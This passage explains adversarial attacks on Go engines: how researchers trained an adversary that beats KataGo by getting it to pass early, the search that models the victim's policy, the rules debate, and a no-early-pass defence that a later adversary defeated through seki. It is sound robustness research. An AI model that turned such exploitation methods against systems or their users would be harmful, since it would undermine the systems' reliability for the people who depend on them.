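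Modern engines had all failed to solve problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical Japanese collection. Thomas Redecker, who helped write a website about the problem, had publicised their failure. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu contacted him and then, to repair this weakness in KataGo, trained it on the problem for a week, starting about 70% of the self-play games from positions in it. The training used the same 28 processors as the 2019 run and lasted more than a third as long as that entire run.

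By 2021, adding known positions had become a regular method. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector (2021) described how KataGo could learn good moves it had overlooked by playing out positions supplied from outside, and concluded that "you can fix blind spots this way." He also asked users to send him any blind spots they knew of in standard corner openings.

Mirror play, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board, received no special treatment. An engine has most of the game to find a good move that also breaks the symmetry, and it usually does, so the strategy wins only occasionally.

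Each of these repairs began with a weakness someone had already noticed. Go players knew about ladders and the Flying Dagger, and Redecker had published the engines' failures on problem 120. Wang and colleagues point out, in discussing ladders, that a hand-written fix doesn't help with a flaw nobody knows about.

KataGo's training included some random variation that could in principle uncover unknown weaknesses. In 2.5% of positions the program also tried an alternative move, and it chose one in twenty of these completely at random, or about one for every 800 positions. Only a quarter of the alternatives continued for another move, so they seldom led far from normal play, whereas an opponent can spend dozens of moves building an unusual position on purpose. The program did not play these side branches to the end of the game, so the network learned from the search's estimate of who was winning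 instead of a real result. If the search misjudged a position, the training data contained the same mistake.

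## The passing attack, November 2022

To find unnoticed weaknesses in a Go engine (the victim), researchers trained a second program (the adversary) solely to beat it. The victim does not change during this training, so the adversary can practise exploiting the same weakness for thousands of games.

### A best response to AlphaZero

DeepMind researchers tried this on AlphaZero first. In game theory, the strategy that scores best against one particular opponent is a best response to that opponent. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let *w* be the share of games that the best response wins, averaged over both colours. The opponent's exploitability is then

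*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × (−1) = 2*w* − 1

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because even a best response wins only half the games against it. Nobody can compute an exact best response to a Go engine, since the game has about 10<sup>170</sup> decision points, but any adversary that wins more than half its games gives a lower bound on the engine's exploitability. An engine that loses 90% of its games to some adversary, for example, has an exploitability of at least 0.8.

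In the 2020 preprint *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained adversaries of this kind against their own copies of AlphaZero for chess and Go. Once one player is fixed, training the other is an ordinary learning problem, so they could reuse AlphaZero's network and search. The only change was that the search took the victim's moves from the victim's policy. In chess, the adversary beat a victim trained for 50,000 steps but not one trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers suspected that it never won a game by luck against the better victims, and so had nothing to learn from.

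The final version, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, appeared in 2022. In games small enough for an exact answer, their method came within about 5% of the true exploitability of fairly good players. In Go they attacked two versions of AlphaZero, each searching with 800 simulations per move, and the adversary won roughly 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. The version that lost more often to the adversary was the better player, winning about 77% of the games between the two. The adversary won far more often when it started against a victim using a single simulation, which was then raised to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% with this method. Wang and colleagues, reading the same curves, give 90% against the victim without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations. They estimate that with 800 simulations this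 AlphaZero ranked between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

In their 2020 preprint, Timbers and colleagues present the Go result "with a caveat" and attribute it to the scoring at the end of the game. The main text of the 2022 version no longer mentions scoring or passing. An engine that passes too early would lose in this way, so they may well have found the weakness two years before anyone showed it in KataGo.

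In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested a different attack. According to Wang and colleagues, Lan's team added two moves to the game record in KataGo's input. They chose moves that barely changed the win rate KataGo estimated with 800 visits, but with 50 visits or fewer KataGo went on to play badly. However, one of the two moves was made for KataGo, and it looked like a poor move that KataGo would not normally have chosen. An attacker who could dictate the victim's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign. The experiment shows that small changes to the input can upset the engine's judgement, but not that an opponent who keeps to the rules can produce such positions.

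### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues, based at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, the research organisation FAR AI and elsewhere, allowed their adversary to make only the moves open to an ordinary player. Members of the team had earlier trained such adversaries against simulated robots, but those robots were far below human level. One of those members, Michael Dennis, then constructed a Go position that KataGo misjudged, which prompted the new project.

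The adversary could run the victim's network on any position and see its outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights. KataGo's users have more access, since anyone can download the program with its weights. Wang and colleagues tracked both the win rate and how much training the adversary needed, because beating the victim with a stronger engine trained for longer would reveal no particular weakness. They wanted an adversary that beat the victim but lost to a third player that the victim could beat.

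The adversary trained by playing against the frozen victim. It learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn to move, because the aim was to beat the victim rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues call this method victim-play.

The adversary also needed a different search. An ordinary engine predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy, which makes sense when it is playing itself. Against KataGo, that would have made the adversary prepare for an opponent that plays like a beginner. At its own turns, the adversary's search therefore follows the usual rule and goes to the move *c* with the highest value of

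*V*(*c*) + α · *p*(*c*) · √(*S* − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*))

*V*(*c*) is the move's average value so far, and *p*(*c*) is its probability under the adversary's policy. *S* and *S*(*c*) are the numbers of visits to the current position and to the move, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. On the victim's turns, the search draws a reply at random from the victim's policy. If that policy gives a pass a probability of 70%, about seven in ten simulations that reach the position continue with a pass. The averages and visit counts exclude unfinished positions where it is the victim's turn, which the adversary's network has not been trained on.

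When a simulated line ends with two passes, the search uses the actual result of the game instead of a network's estimate. It therefore rewards any move that leads to a position where KataGo's policy favours passing and the adversary is ahead on the count. The adversary can find these moves without any information about why KataGo passes.

This search perfectly predicts a victim that plays without search, apart from some averaging over rotated and reflected boards, but it underestimates a victim that searches. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version that runs the victim's own search at every position where the victim is to move. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search, so they used the second version mainly for tests.

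The adversary's network started with random weights. Wang and colleagues hoped that an untrained network would find weaknesses that a competent player would never look for. But an untrained network loses almost every game to KataGo, the same problem that had stopped the chess adversary. KataGo's extra outputs helped a little, because a network can learn which player ends up owning each point even from a lost game. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of six checkpoints, taken from the networks that KataGo's developers saved throughout its training and published. The adversary faced them from oldest to newest, all playing without search, and moved on to the next whenever its win rate passed 50%. The first, checkpoint 127, came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was Latest, the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time.

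### How a typical game goes

According to FAR AI's *Pass attack*, a web page with sample games, the adversary claims a small territory in one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo. It then places weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before it has finished securing the area. The adversary passes too, and the game ends.

A simplified position on a 9 by 9 board has the same features. White is the adversary, Black is the victim, each has played ten stones, and it is Black's turn:

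```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  W  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  B  B  B  B
.  .  .  .  B  W  W  W  W
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  W  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
```

Suppose the two white stones on the left are dead. If the players removed them, Black would lead by 61 points to 20 before komi. But if Black and then White pass with those stones still on the board, White has ten stones and the twelve empty points in the corner, while Black has just ten stones, because the remaining empty points reach both colours and count for neither. White wins by 22 to 10 before komi.

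The corner can be small because of area scoring. If both sides have played the same number of stones and captured none, the stones cancel out and, leaving komi aside, the winner is whoever has more empty points that no enemy stone can reach. Here White has twelve such points and Black has none.

Wang and colleagues played all their games under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, with a komi of 6½ on the full board. The modification doesn't help the victim, because its area is far from pass-alive.

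### Results against the network without search

The best adversary beat Latest in 1,047 of 1,048 games on the full board. The adversary used 600 visits per move, while Latest played from its policy without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost in 247. It won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After its last move, Latest always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but was one move away from losing by 86.

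The adversary's training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, an Nvidia graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo up to Latest took at least 15,881 V100 days, so the adversary used at most 0.13% as much computation. It had played about 92,000 games, compared with 57 million for Latest. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 for Latest, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation.

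Even without search, Latest was a strong player. On the KGS Go server, bots running a slightly weaker network without search ranked alongside the top 100 players in Europe. A second estimate, based on chains of results between programs, put Latest at the level of a weak professional. It relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C.

The adversary itself breaks that pattern. Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors and a novice at Go, played it twice on the full board. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he won by 314.5 points as White and by 253.5 as Black. The first margin is 308 points plus komi, on a board with 361 points. The games lasted 428 and 473 moves, more than the board has points, so the players must have captured many stones. Wang had helped to build the adversary and knew not to pass early.

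The test was somewhat unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted Wang's moves as if he were Latest. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of him would have changed the outcome, because the adversary did badly even against other versions of KataGo. For much of its training, it had beaten checkpoint 127, a weaker network than Latest, in more than 90% of games. That rate fell to about 22% as the adversary continued to train against Latest and learned what makes that particular network pass.

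The attack also worked on smaller boards, down to 7 by 7, though on boards of 12 by 12 or smaller the adversary sometimes played around the edge instead of settling in one corner. Wu later confirmed the weakness independently.

### Attacks that need no training

Loose stones and a well-timed pass sound simple enough to program by hand. To see whether the trained adversary was doing anything more, Wang and colleagues wrote four fixed strategies based partly on its games:

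- Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- Spiral fills the same rings in order, moving anticlockwise.
- Random chooses any legal move with equal probability.
- Mirror copies the opponent's last move across a diagonal of the board.

If the victim passes when the score favours the attacker, each strategy also passes and wins. None of them uses the victim's network or involves any training.

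Edge, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, did best of the four strategies. It won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search, even though that network is strong enough to beat amateurs. All four strategies did far worse than the trained adversary. Their wins usually depended on komi, and they almost never won as Black. Random stones along the edge enclose few points, so if the victim passes before it has secured any territory, the two scores can be close enough for White's 6½ points of komi to decide the game. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, probably because its corner gives it a lead that doesn't depend on komi.

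Checkpoint 127 without search did even worse, losing every game to both Edge and Random. Yet the fully trained adversary beat this network only about a fifth of the time. The older network evidently had a serious weakness of its own, which an adversary specialised in beating Latest mostly failed to exploit. One adversary's low win rate is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from others.

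### Why a little search helps so much

The victims in all these results played without search. With its search set to 200 visits, the trained adversary won all 160 games against Latest without search. When Latest was allowed 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15.3%, and giving the adversary more visits did not bring it back up.

Part of that drop came from the adversary modelling its opponent incorrectly. Its search still assumed that Latest would play straight from the policy, so it steered towards positions where the policy favoured a pass but Latest's search might not. The same adversary won 87.8% of its games at 8 visits when it used the second version of the search, which simulates the victim's search. With this version it won only 8% at 16 visits, and it won no games from 32 visits on.

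Search can prevent this loss because the danger is only two moves ahead. In the 9 by 9 position, Black's network might give a pass the highest probability and evaluate the resulting position as a near-certain win. Without search, Black passes. A search also examines White's replies, including a second pass, which ends the game. The search then scores the final board instead of using the network's evaluation, and records a loss for Black. Each further visit to the two passes adds another loss to the average, so the search shifts to other moves, such as those that capture the loose white stones.

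A very small search can still miss this. It has to examine the pass and then choose White's pass from among all the replies, and the first losses are averaged with the network's optimistic estimate. But a few dozen visits are usually enough, because the search doesn't have to judge a difficult position or read a long sequence. Leela Zero's old check, which counted the board before every pass, would give the same warning without any search. According to FAR AI, the adversary loses when the victim plays on until the board is full.

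Few people would run KataGo for serious play with so little search. Its training used far more, with full searches of 600 visits per move at first and 1,500 later. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest ranks among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits and becomes superhuman only beyond about 128. By that estimate, the passing attack beat a strong player but never a superhuman one.

The limit of 32 visits applies to this adversary, which trained only against victims without search. Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary in stages against a victim that used search, and it still won 65% of games at 800 visits. If their victim also lost because of the final scoring, an adversary trained this way may be able to set up endings that a much larger search misjudges. Their victim was a different engine, though, and DeepMind never released it, so Wang and colleagues could not test it.

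## Was the engine at fault, or the rules?

Many Go players who saw the passing attack in November 2022 replied that KataGo had not really lost. In the sample games it surrounded most of the board, and the enemy stones inside its area were dead. Human players would remove those stones and give KataGo the win. On this view, the adversary exposed no flaw in KataGo's play and won only because of a scoring convention that people don't use.

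### The objection

The longest argument was on Reddit's machine-learning forum, in a thread where xutw21 shared the paper. ThatSpysASpy wrote that KataGo's pass was correct, because ordinary scoring would give it the territory it had supposedly failed to secure. Dendriform1491 looked at the game records and found the adversary's stones surrounded, with no room to make eyes. If so, KataGo had not passed too early, and the only fault was in the counting. Bitter_Ad_7063, who claimed a rank of 6-dan, had never heard of the rules and called the research worthless.

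Another user, picardythird, disputed a narrower claim. Adam Gleave, the paper's other lead author, had written in the thread that Tromp-Taylor was the standard for evaluating Go programs. picardythird called this misleading because Chinese-style area scoring and Japanese-style territory scoring are far more common in actual play. The objection has some support, since DeepMind scored AlphaGo Zero's tournament and evaluation games by Chinese rules. Gleave's claim also has some support, since Wu had used Tromp-Taylor rules when he tested KataGo against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

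Players on the Online Go Server's forum reacted similarly in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022). The first poster asked whether people could now use the trick to climb the server's rankings. Others answered that every rule set on the server includes a phase for removing dead stones, and one reported that the server scored the sample game correctly under Chinese rules. That player thought the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset", and added that an engine that captured every dead stone before passing would be no fun to play against and not much use for analysis.

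The critics could also object to how the games ended. Reddit user new_name_who_dis_ wrote that a person in KataGo's place would pass, tell the opponent that the stones were obviously dead, and resume play if the opponent disagreed. The AGA rules and Tromp and Taylor's optional shortcut both allow this. In the tests, the second pass ended the game, so KataGo could not show that the stones were dead by capturing them.

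Passing too early can cause trouble even on a server that removes dead stones. In the server's forum thread, a former moderator recalled that a couple of years earlier, a cheat had provoked a bot into passing too early and exploited this from several accounts. A second person started doing the same, and the moderator shut the affected bots down for a few days until their owner fixed them. The moderator withheld the technical details, so these bots may have had a different weakness from KataGo's.

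### Losing the game and playing worse Go

The critics were right that the adversary did not play better Go, but Wang and colleagues never claimed that it did. They wrote in their abstract that amateurs easily beat the adversary and that it won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. FAR AI describes KataGo's confidence as right "in a way", because KataGo could easily have captured most of the stones.

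The games support this. In the sample of 250, KataGo won all three games in which it did not pass. Three games are few, but they suggest that KataGo was also winning under the mechanical rules and could have won by playing on, without anyone agreeing to remove dead stones.

The engine still lost 247 of those games under the test's rules. If someone had set it to pass politely or had trained it for different rules, the pass was reasonable and the test was unfair. But if it had trained for these rules and was playing under them, the pass was a mistake, even though it would look sensible to a person.

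### Settings and scoring rules

Wang and colleagues had KataGo's friendlyPassOk option off, so its passes were not a courtesy that its opponent failed to return. They ran most of their games with KataGo's match command, which does not support the option, and disabled every human-style feature for the rest. Gleave added in the Reddit thread that they had also switched off some bonuses for passing when the score is close, a change that made KataGo harder to beat.

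Such bonuses could still slightly influence the network, because Wu had used one in the 2019 training run, and changing a setting before a match does not undo what a network has learned. But that bonus applied only when passing and playing on would lead to the same score, and in the adversary's games the scores were very different. Even with the bonus, passing would not have been the better choice for a network that evaluated the position correctly.

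KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and Wang and colleagues set them to the modified Tromp-Taylor rules. This contradicts Background-Try3987's claim in xutw21's thread that KataGo lacked this information. Background-Try3987 also argued that a person without it would lose in the same way. Wang and colleagues built their adversary from a copy of KataGo's program and, according to Gleave, did not change the scoring code. Only the games with the four hand-written strategies used a separate scoring script, which the team checked against KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues conclude that KataGo "loses under the rules it was both trained and configured to use."

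KataGo would still have lost under a different kind of area scoring. In KataGo's published rules, the options for ko, suicide, tax and the button affect which moves are legal, when the game ends or how many points a player gets. None of them removes dead stones before an area count. Only SelfPlayOpts does, and only in pass-alive territory. One of the paper's authors has said that KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules it ever supported.

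Gleave overstated one part of this defence when he told the Reddit thread, citing Wu's 2019 paper, that KataGo had trained primarily with Tromp-Taylor rules. That was true of the 2019 run, in which every game used area scoring. But Latest came from later runs, and Wu estimated that the modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up only a few percent of its training data.

### Dead stones outside pass-alive territory

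Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later joined the research team, suggested in the thread that the modification was to blame. If KataGo had learned that it didn't need to capture some dead stones because they were removed automatically, and the researchers had then tested it under rules that required it to capture them, the mismatch would explain every loss.

Gleave replied that the test used the same modification as the training, but that KataGo's areas did not qualify as pass-alive. Pelrine had taken the term to mean that no single enemy move could break into the area, but it actually requires the surrounding groups to survive any number of enemy moves in a row.

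The 9 by 9 position in the previous section shows the difference. White cannot damage Black's wall with one move, but could capture all of it if Black kept passing, so the two dead white stones stay on the board.

Pelrine then noticed that the adversary's corner was not pass-alive either, and asked why it counted. It counted because it contained none of KataGo's stones, and Tromp-Taylor scoring counts such territory whether or not the groups around it are safe. Even one dead KataGo stone there would have cancelled the adversary's territory too, and KataGo would have won by komi, since it was White in that game.

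This exchange changed Pelrine's mind. If KataGo was losing under its own training rules, the attack had to be more than an exploit of the rules, and Pelrine now suspected that KataGo could not properly judge which areas were pass-alive. In some of the sample games, two moves in a row would have let the adversary capture something or change the status of a group. These local positions could easily occur in a normal game.

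A weaker version of Pelrine's first idea is still possible. KataGo may have learned from pass-alive areas that it can leave loose stones alone, then applied the lesson to areas that only look pass-alive. That would be the engine's mistake under rules it had trained on. Researchers could test this by training a comparable network on the original Tromp-Taylor rules, which remove no stones at scoring, and attacking it in the same way.

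### Positions missing from self-play

Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged these positions because they differ greatly from those in its self-play games. Their main evidence is the size of the error. Latest predicted an almost certain win, by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

These estimates were wrong regardless of how this particular opponent was likely to play, because once KataGo had passed, any opponent could win immediately by passing too. To evaluate the position correctly, the network only had to account for the possibility of the game ending there and the score that would result.

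The adversary's own network evaluated the same games almost perfectly. It gave itself a 98.6% chance of winning and won 98.8% of the games. At its second-to-last move, its mean squared error was 3.18, compared with 49,742 for the victim, KataGo. Their square roots give typical errors of about 1.8 points for the adversary and 223 for KataGo, which is close to the 221 points between KataGo's predicted win and its actual loss.

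Wang and colleagues take this as proof that nothing fundamental prevents neural networks from predicting such results. The adversary's network was also far smaller than KataGo's, so size cannot have been the obstacle. However, the adversary had an easier task. It had played thousands of games against this one opponent and only needed to predict how those games would end, whereas KataGo has to evaluate positions from all kinds of games under many sets of rules. The comparison shows that a network can learn these positions if it trains on them, but not how many of them KataGo had trained on.

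Two critics in xutw21's thread offered explanations for why KataGo didn't learn when to pass from its training games, even though they all ended with a score. Both explanations support the researchers' conjecture. Background-Try3987 pointed out that a player who is behind in self-play does not pass while there is still somewhere to play. By the time both sides pass, the winner has captured most of the dead stones, so self-play games rarely end with many of them still on the board.

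The other explanation, from ummicantthinkof1, is that search keeps these positions out of training. A player in training might evaluate scattering stones in the opponent's area in case the opponent passes. Its search would show that the opponent, which is also searching, can respond correctly, so it would drop the plan. The position then never arises, and the network never learns the right response. Gleave had argued earlier in the thread that a network without search should play roughly like an older version with search, because it learns to imitate the search. But it can only learn this in positions that were searched during training.

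KataGo's training program may have widened the gap in its training data, because it recorded fewer positions from games that already looked decided. Games like the adversary's would have looked decided, since KataGo put the adversary's chance of winning below 0.5%. Even when self-play produced similar endings, most of their positions were probably left out of the training data.

David Wu, who wrote in the thread as icosaplex, also thought the adversary's positions were far outside KataGo's training. He called the research good and interesting. Even with tens of thousands of playouts, he wrote, KataGo or another engine misses a major tactic that the human players judged correctly, perhaps once in every couple of top professional games. He suspected that people sometimes reach kinds of positions that self-play would not. He thought AlphaZero's method gives superhuman play only in positions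 resembling those from self-play, which may not cover everything that matters in a game as large as Go.

Wu disputed the researchers' claim about their victim's strength. In the first version of the paper, the adversary won up to 54% of its games against Latest with 64 visits, a setting the team described as near-superhuman. Wu replied that 64 visits might be just enough for superhuman play in familiar positions, but that an engine would need more in unfamiliar ones. He noted that engines in serious matches usually search millions or tens of millions of positions per move. The researchers dropped the claim for this attack in the 2023 version, after finding that the adversary could not win when Latest used 32 or more visits. Gleave had already agreed that it was fair to criticize the team for testing one component of a system designed to search.

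Nobody seems to have measured the gap in the training data directly. Pelrine asked in the thread whether KataGo ever passed early enough in self-play to change the score, and Gleave did not answer that part. KataGo's training games are available online. Wang and colleagues used the archive to count the games, and someone could also use it to count how often an area-scored game reached a board full of loose stones with the leading side about to pass.

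Wu suggested that the network might have had too little practice with these positions, in which case more training would fix the problem. Or the weakness might resemble that of image classifiers, which can misread a picture after tiny changes and are very hard to protect. As a further experiment, he proposed training KataGo to avoid the pass and to expect the opponent's pass in reply, then freezing it and training a new adversary against it. If the new adversary won after small adjustments, the extra training would have given only narrow protection.

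### The effect of training on many rules

Training KataGo on a mixture of rules might also have contributed to the error, because a pass that loses under area scoring can be correct under territory scoring, where the clean-up comes later. In most training positions where a player was about to pass with scattered enemy stones behind a solid wall, the pass may have been correct. The network could have learned to pass based mainly on the arrangement of the stones, giving too little weight to the input that specifies the scoring rule.

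KataGo's score prediction is consistent with this. Ignoring komi, a lead of 134.5 points on a full-size board means a score of about 248 to 113, roughly what we would expect if KataGo owned everything outside the adversary's corner. But a network trained only on area scoring might make the same prediction if that prediction were based on both sides finishing the game properly, so we can't settle the question from this figure.

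AlphaZero's losses are some evidence against the idea. It trained only under Tromp-Taylor rules, without KataGo's modification, yet it too lost many games to the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained. It is only a guess that AlphaZero lost them by passing too early, but if it did, this weakness can develop without mixed rules or the automatic removal of stones.

Researchers could test the effect of mixed rules by training two otherwise identical networks, one on area scoring alone and one on the full mixture, and then training an adversary against each. A simpler check, which needs no training, would be to run Latest on the same position twice, with the rules input set first to area scoring and then to territory scoring. If the probability of passing barely changed, the scoring rule would be having little effect on that choice. Wang and colleagues report neither test, and all the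 KataGo networks they attacked came from training runs that already included Japanese rules. No published experiment appears to have separated the effect of mixed rules from that of positions missing from training.

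## Forbidding early passes, and what that broke

Wang and colleagues left KataGo's network unchanged and added code that stops the engine from passing early, regardless of the network's output. They wanted to test whether passing early was what lost the games and to find other weaknesses. FAR AI explains that the early adversaries all exploited KataGo's passing and that the new code kept later ones from relying on the same exploit.

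### How the defence works

The defended engine searches in the usual way, and the added code then restricts its choice of move:

- The engine may not pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, the area enclosed by groups that would survive even if their owner passed for ever.
- It may not play inside that territory.
- If it has no other legal moves, it may pass.

A ban on passing alone could make the engine destroy its own groups. Late in a game, the network may be confident only in the pass. Once the code removes that option, the engine has to choose among moves that the network rates poorly, and some of them fill its own eyes. Take this black group in the corner of a larger board, and suppose White has filled all its outside liberties:

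```
2   B  B  B  B
1   .  B  .  B
    a  b  c  d
```

White cannot capture the group, no matter how many moves it makes in a row. But if Black plays a1, the group's only remaining liberty is c1, and White can capture all seven stones by playing there. The code therefore stops the engine from playing in its own pass-alive territory. This restriction does little harm in the tests, because the modified Tromp-Taylor rules remove any enemy stones in that territory before counting.

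In the 9 by 9 position that illustrated the passing attack, Black has no pass-alive territory, so the defence would make Black keep playing. Black could capture the two loose white stones in eight moves if White kept passing, but would then have to continue until its own groups were pass-alive. Under territory scoring, the eight capturing moves alone would lower Black's score by eight points, so the defence suits only area scoring.

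According to FAR AI, games against the defended engine usually continue until every point is pass-alive and the game stops automatically.

### Testing whether the pass caused the losses

The adversary had won all but one game when Latest played without search, but it lost all 1,000 games against the defended Latest. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, it lost all 1,600.

These results are stronger evidence about the cause than the earlier sample of 250 games, which included only three without a pass. Those three might have differed in other ways, whereas in the new tests the team kept the same network and adversary and changed only the moves KataGo could choose. If the adversary's odd stones had also made KataGo misplay the fighting, the adversary should still have won some games. It won none of the 1,600, so its true win rate against the defended engine is probably below 0.2%.

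The code that banned early passes also stopped KataGo from playing in its own pass-alive territory. The second change can hardly explain the result, because KataGo's areas in the lost games were far from pass-alive. The ban on passing must account for nearly all of the difference.

The defence also stopped most of the team's simple hand-written attacks. None of the four did well against the defended Latest, even when it played without search, though Mirror won very occasionally. Checkpoint 127, the older network that had lost every game to Edge and Random, now lost only to Mirror. This suggests that Checkpoint 127 had also been losing because it passed too early, though apparently in different positions from Latest, since the adversary trained against Latest seldom beat Checkpoint 127.

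None of these opponents had trained against the defended engine, so the tests show that the old attacks depended on the pass, but not that the defended engine was safe. When the team trained a new adversary against it, that adversary learned to win by capturing groups that form a loop.

### The cost in playing strength

Wang and colleagues also played the defended Latest against the undefended one. The defended engine won 456 of 1,000 games when both played without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits per move. They describe the two as about equally strong.

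That is a fair description, but the defence probably made the engine slightly weaker. Two equal players would finish at least this far from 500 wins in fewer than 2% of 1,000-game matches, and here it happened in both matches. The paper doesn't examine these losses. Some may have come from positions in which the engine needed to pass but the code prevented it.

### When the right move is to pass

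The clearest case is a seki, where neither side should attack. Here is an example on a small board, with Black to play:

```
2   .  .  B  .  B  W  .  B  W  .  W  .
1   B  B  B  B  B  W  .  B  W  W  W  W
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h  i  j  k  l
```

Black's large group on the left has two eyes, and so does White's on the right. Between them, the white stones at f1 and f2 and the black stones at h1 and h2 have no eyes and share their last two liberties, g1 and g2. If both players pass, Black has nine stones and three empty points, and White has eight stones and two empty points. Without komi, Black wins 12 to 10.

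The defended engine cannot pass here. It may not play at a2, b2 or d2, which are its own pass-alive territory, and a stone at j2 or l2 would be suicide. That leaves g1 and g2. If it plays g2, White replies at g1 and captures that stone and the two at h1 and h2. White now leads by 14 to 10, and can keep that lead by answering correctly if Black plays on in the space.

The automatic end of the game doesn't help Black either. The four stones in the middle are not pass-alive, so the game would continue for as long as the seki remained on the board. The defence forbids passing while any legal move remains outside pass-alive territory, even if it is a move that both players should avoid.

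Wang and colleagues give an example on a full-size board. Black is winning, neither side can capture the other's large groups, and the only points that matter are two shared liberties in a seki in the bottom-left corner. Both the undefended and defended versions of Latest play Black with 128 visits. The undefended version passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. The defended version is forced to play on one of the shared liberties, so White takes the other, captures Black's stones and wins by 25.5, a swing of 34 points.

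More search may not solve this problem. The code removes the pass only after the search has finished, so the search can still include lines in which the engine passes later. The engine could enter a seki that looks favourable because the search doesn't account for the engine eventually having to break it.

The team discovered this weakness when they trained another adversary against the defended engine. They started it from checkpoint 63, an early KataGo network, whereas their main adversaries had started from random weights. It consistently set up similar seki and beat the defended Latest but lost to the undefended version, so it was exploiting the added code. We cannot tell from one training run whether the different starting point led it to seki, although a network that could already play some Go may have learned to construct them more easily.

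A narrower rule might have avoided the problem. Leela Zero's older check ruled out a pass only if the player would lose on the immediate count. It would let Black pass in the small example above, because Black is ahead by 12 to 10. It would have stopped KataGo from passing in the passing attack, because KataGo was far behind on that count. The published tests don't include this alternative.

### Playing against people

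The defended engine also frustrates human players, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because it keeps playing when the game is clearly won or lost. Niu and Müller found that amateurs usually stop when Benson's test can prove only a small part of the board safe, so the engine could have to make many more moves in areas that both players already considered settled.

People could accept the extra moves in a robustness test, but not in an ordinary server game where the players agree on which stones are dead. KataGo already had an option for those games, friendlyPassOk, which was added in version 1.8.1, before anyone published the passing attack. The comments in *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo's sample configuration file for the Go Text Protocol (GTP), describe it as a rules setting that determines whether a player may pass before capturing all the dead stones.

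### What KataGo's own settings do

The same file has a setting, conservativePass, that is on by default. With it on, KataGo never treats its own pass as ending the game, even when two passes would end it with a win under the Tromp-Taylor rules. The developers recommend this setting for analysis and for servers that may score games differently.

In the earlier 9 by 9 game, White has one dead stone on Black's side and Black has just passed. If KataGo is White, passing would win on the mechanical count but lose on a server where the players remove the dead stone. With conservativePass on, KataGo doesn't rely on the mechanical win. This prevents a different mistake from the one in the passing attack, where KataGo passed first and the adversary's pass ended the game.

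Under territory scoring, another default, preventCleanupPhase, keeps KataGo from entering the clean-up phases in GTP play, because they may confuse people. *gtp_example.cfg* suggests turning it off when KataGo plays itself or another program that follows exactly the same rules. While the setting is on, KataGo lacks the protection against an early pass that the clean-up phases gave it in training, and the players or the server have to deal with the dead stones.

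The sample file also has two time-saving settings that could make a mistaken pass more likely. One reduces the search to 40% of its normal size when KataGo is almost certain it is winning, with a threshold of 0.95, and the other halves the search after an opponent's pass. In the passing attack, KataGo's confidence was well above that threshold just before it lost, so the first reduction would have applied. But the file allows 500 visits per move, so even if the two reductions combined, KataGo would still use 100 visits, well above the 32 at which the adversary stopped winning. The developers advise users to disable these reductions in controlled matches between programs.

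KataGo version 1.12.4 dealt with a problem in deeper searches. Its release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe positions that the network badly misjudges but that a search would normally correct. If the search explored a pass and the opponent passed in reply, this could prevent or greatly delay the correction, because a line that ends with two passes contains no further moves that could reveal the mistake. The developers added what they called a "crude hack" against this, controlled by a setting named enablePassingHacks.

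The same release made the search distinguish more carefully between rules that require players to capture dead stones before the end of the game and rules that don't. The distinction matters whenever a line of play the search explores reaches the end of the game. The developers made both changes in response to a rare oddity they had noticed only a week or two earlier. In the release notes, they don't connect the oddity with the passing attack, which worked best when KataGo did not search at all.

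KataGo enables enablePassingHacks by default for GTP play and analysis, but not elsewhere. Someone repeating the passing attack using the match command in a newer version of KataGo would therefore need to check this setting before comparing the results with games played through GTP.

According to KataGo's *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes* (2025), version 1.16.0 added a setting called enableMorePassingHacks, which makes the engine search both passing and other moves properly whenever a pass would end the game. It is also on by default for GTP play and analysis. If the search also applies this to the opponent's possible replies, it should quickly find that an early pass allows the opponent to end the game and win. But the setting works only with enough visits, and none of these settings forbids an early pass. An engine that plays directly from its network, without searching,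 would not benefit from them.

Even these limited changes needed later repairs. KataGo 1.16.3 fixed faulty searches that some of the passing options had caused. Version 1.16.4 fixed a problem with a feature that adjusts the network's evaluations using errors the search has found in similar local patterns. KataGo no longer applies this feature to positions that follow a pass, because a pass adds no stone and so leaves no local pattern to compare.

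## The attack on groups that form a loop, 2023

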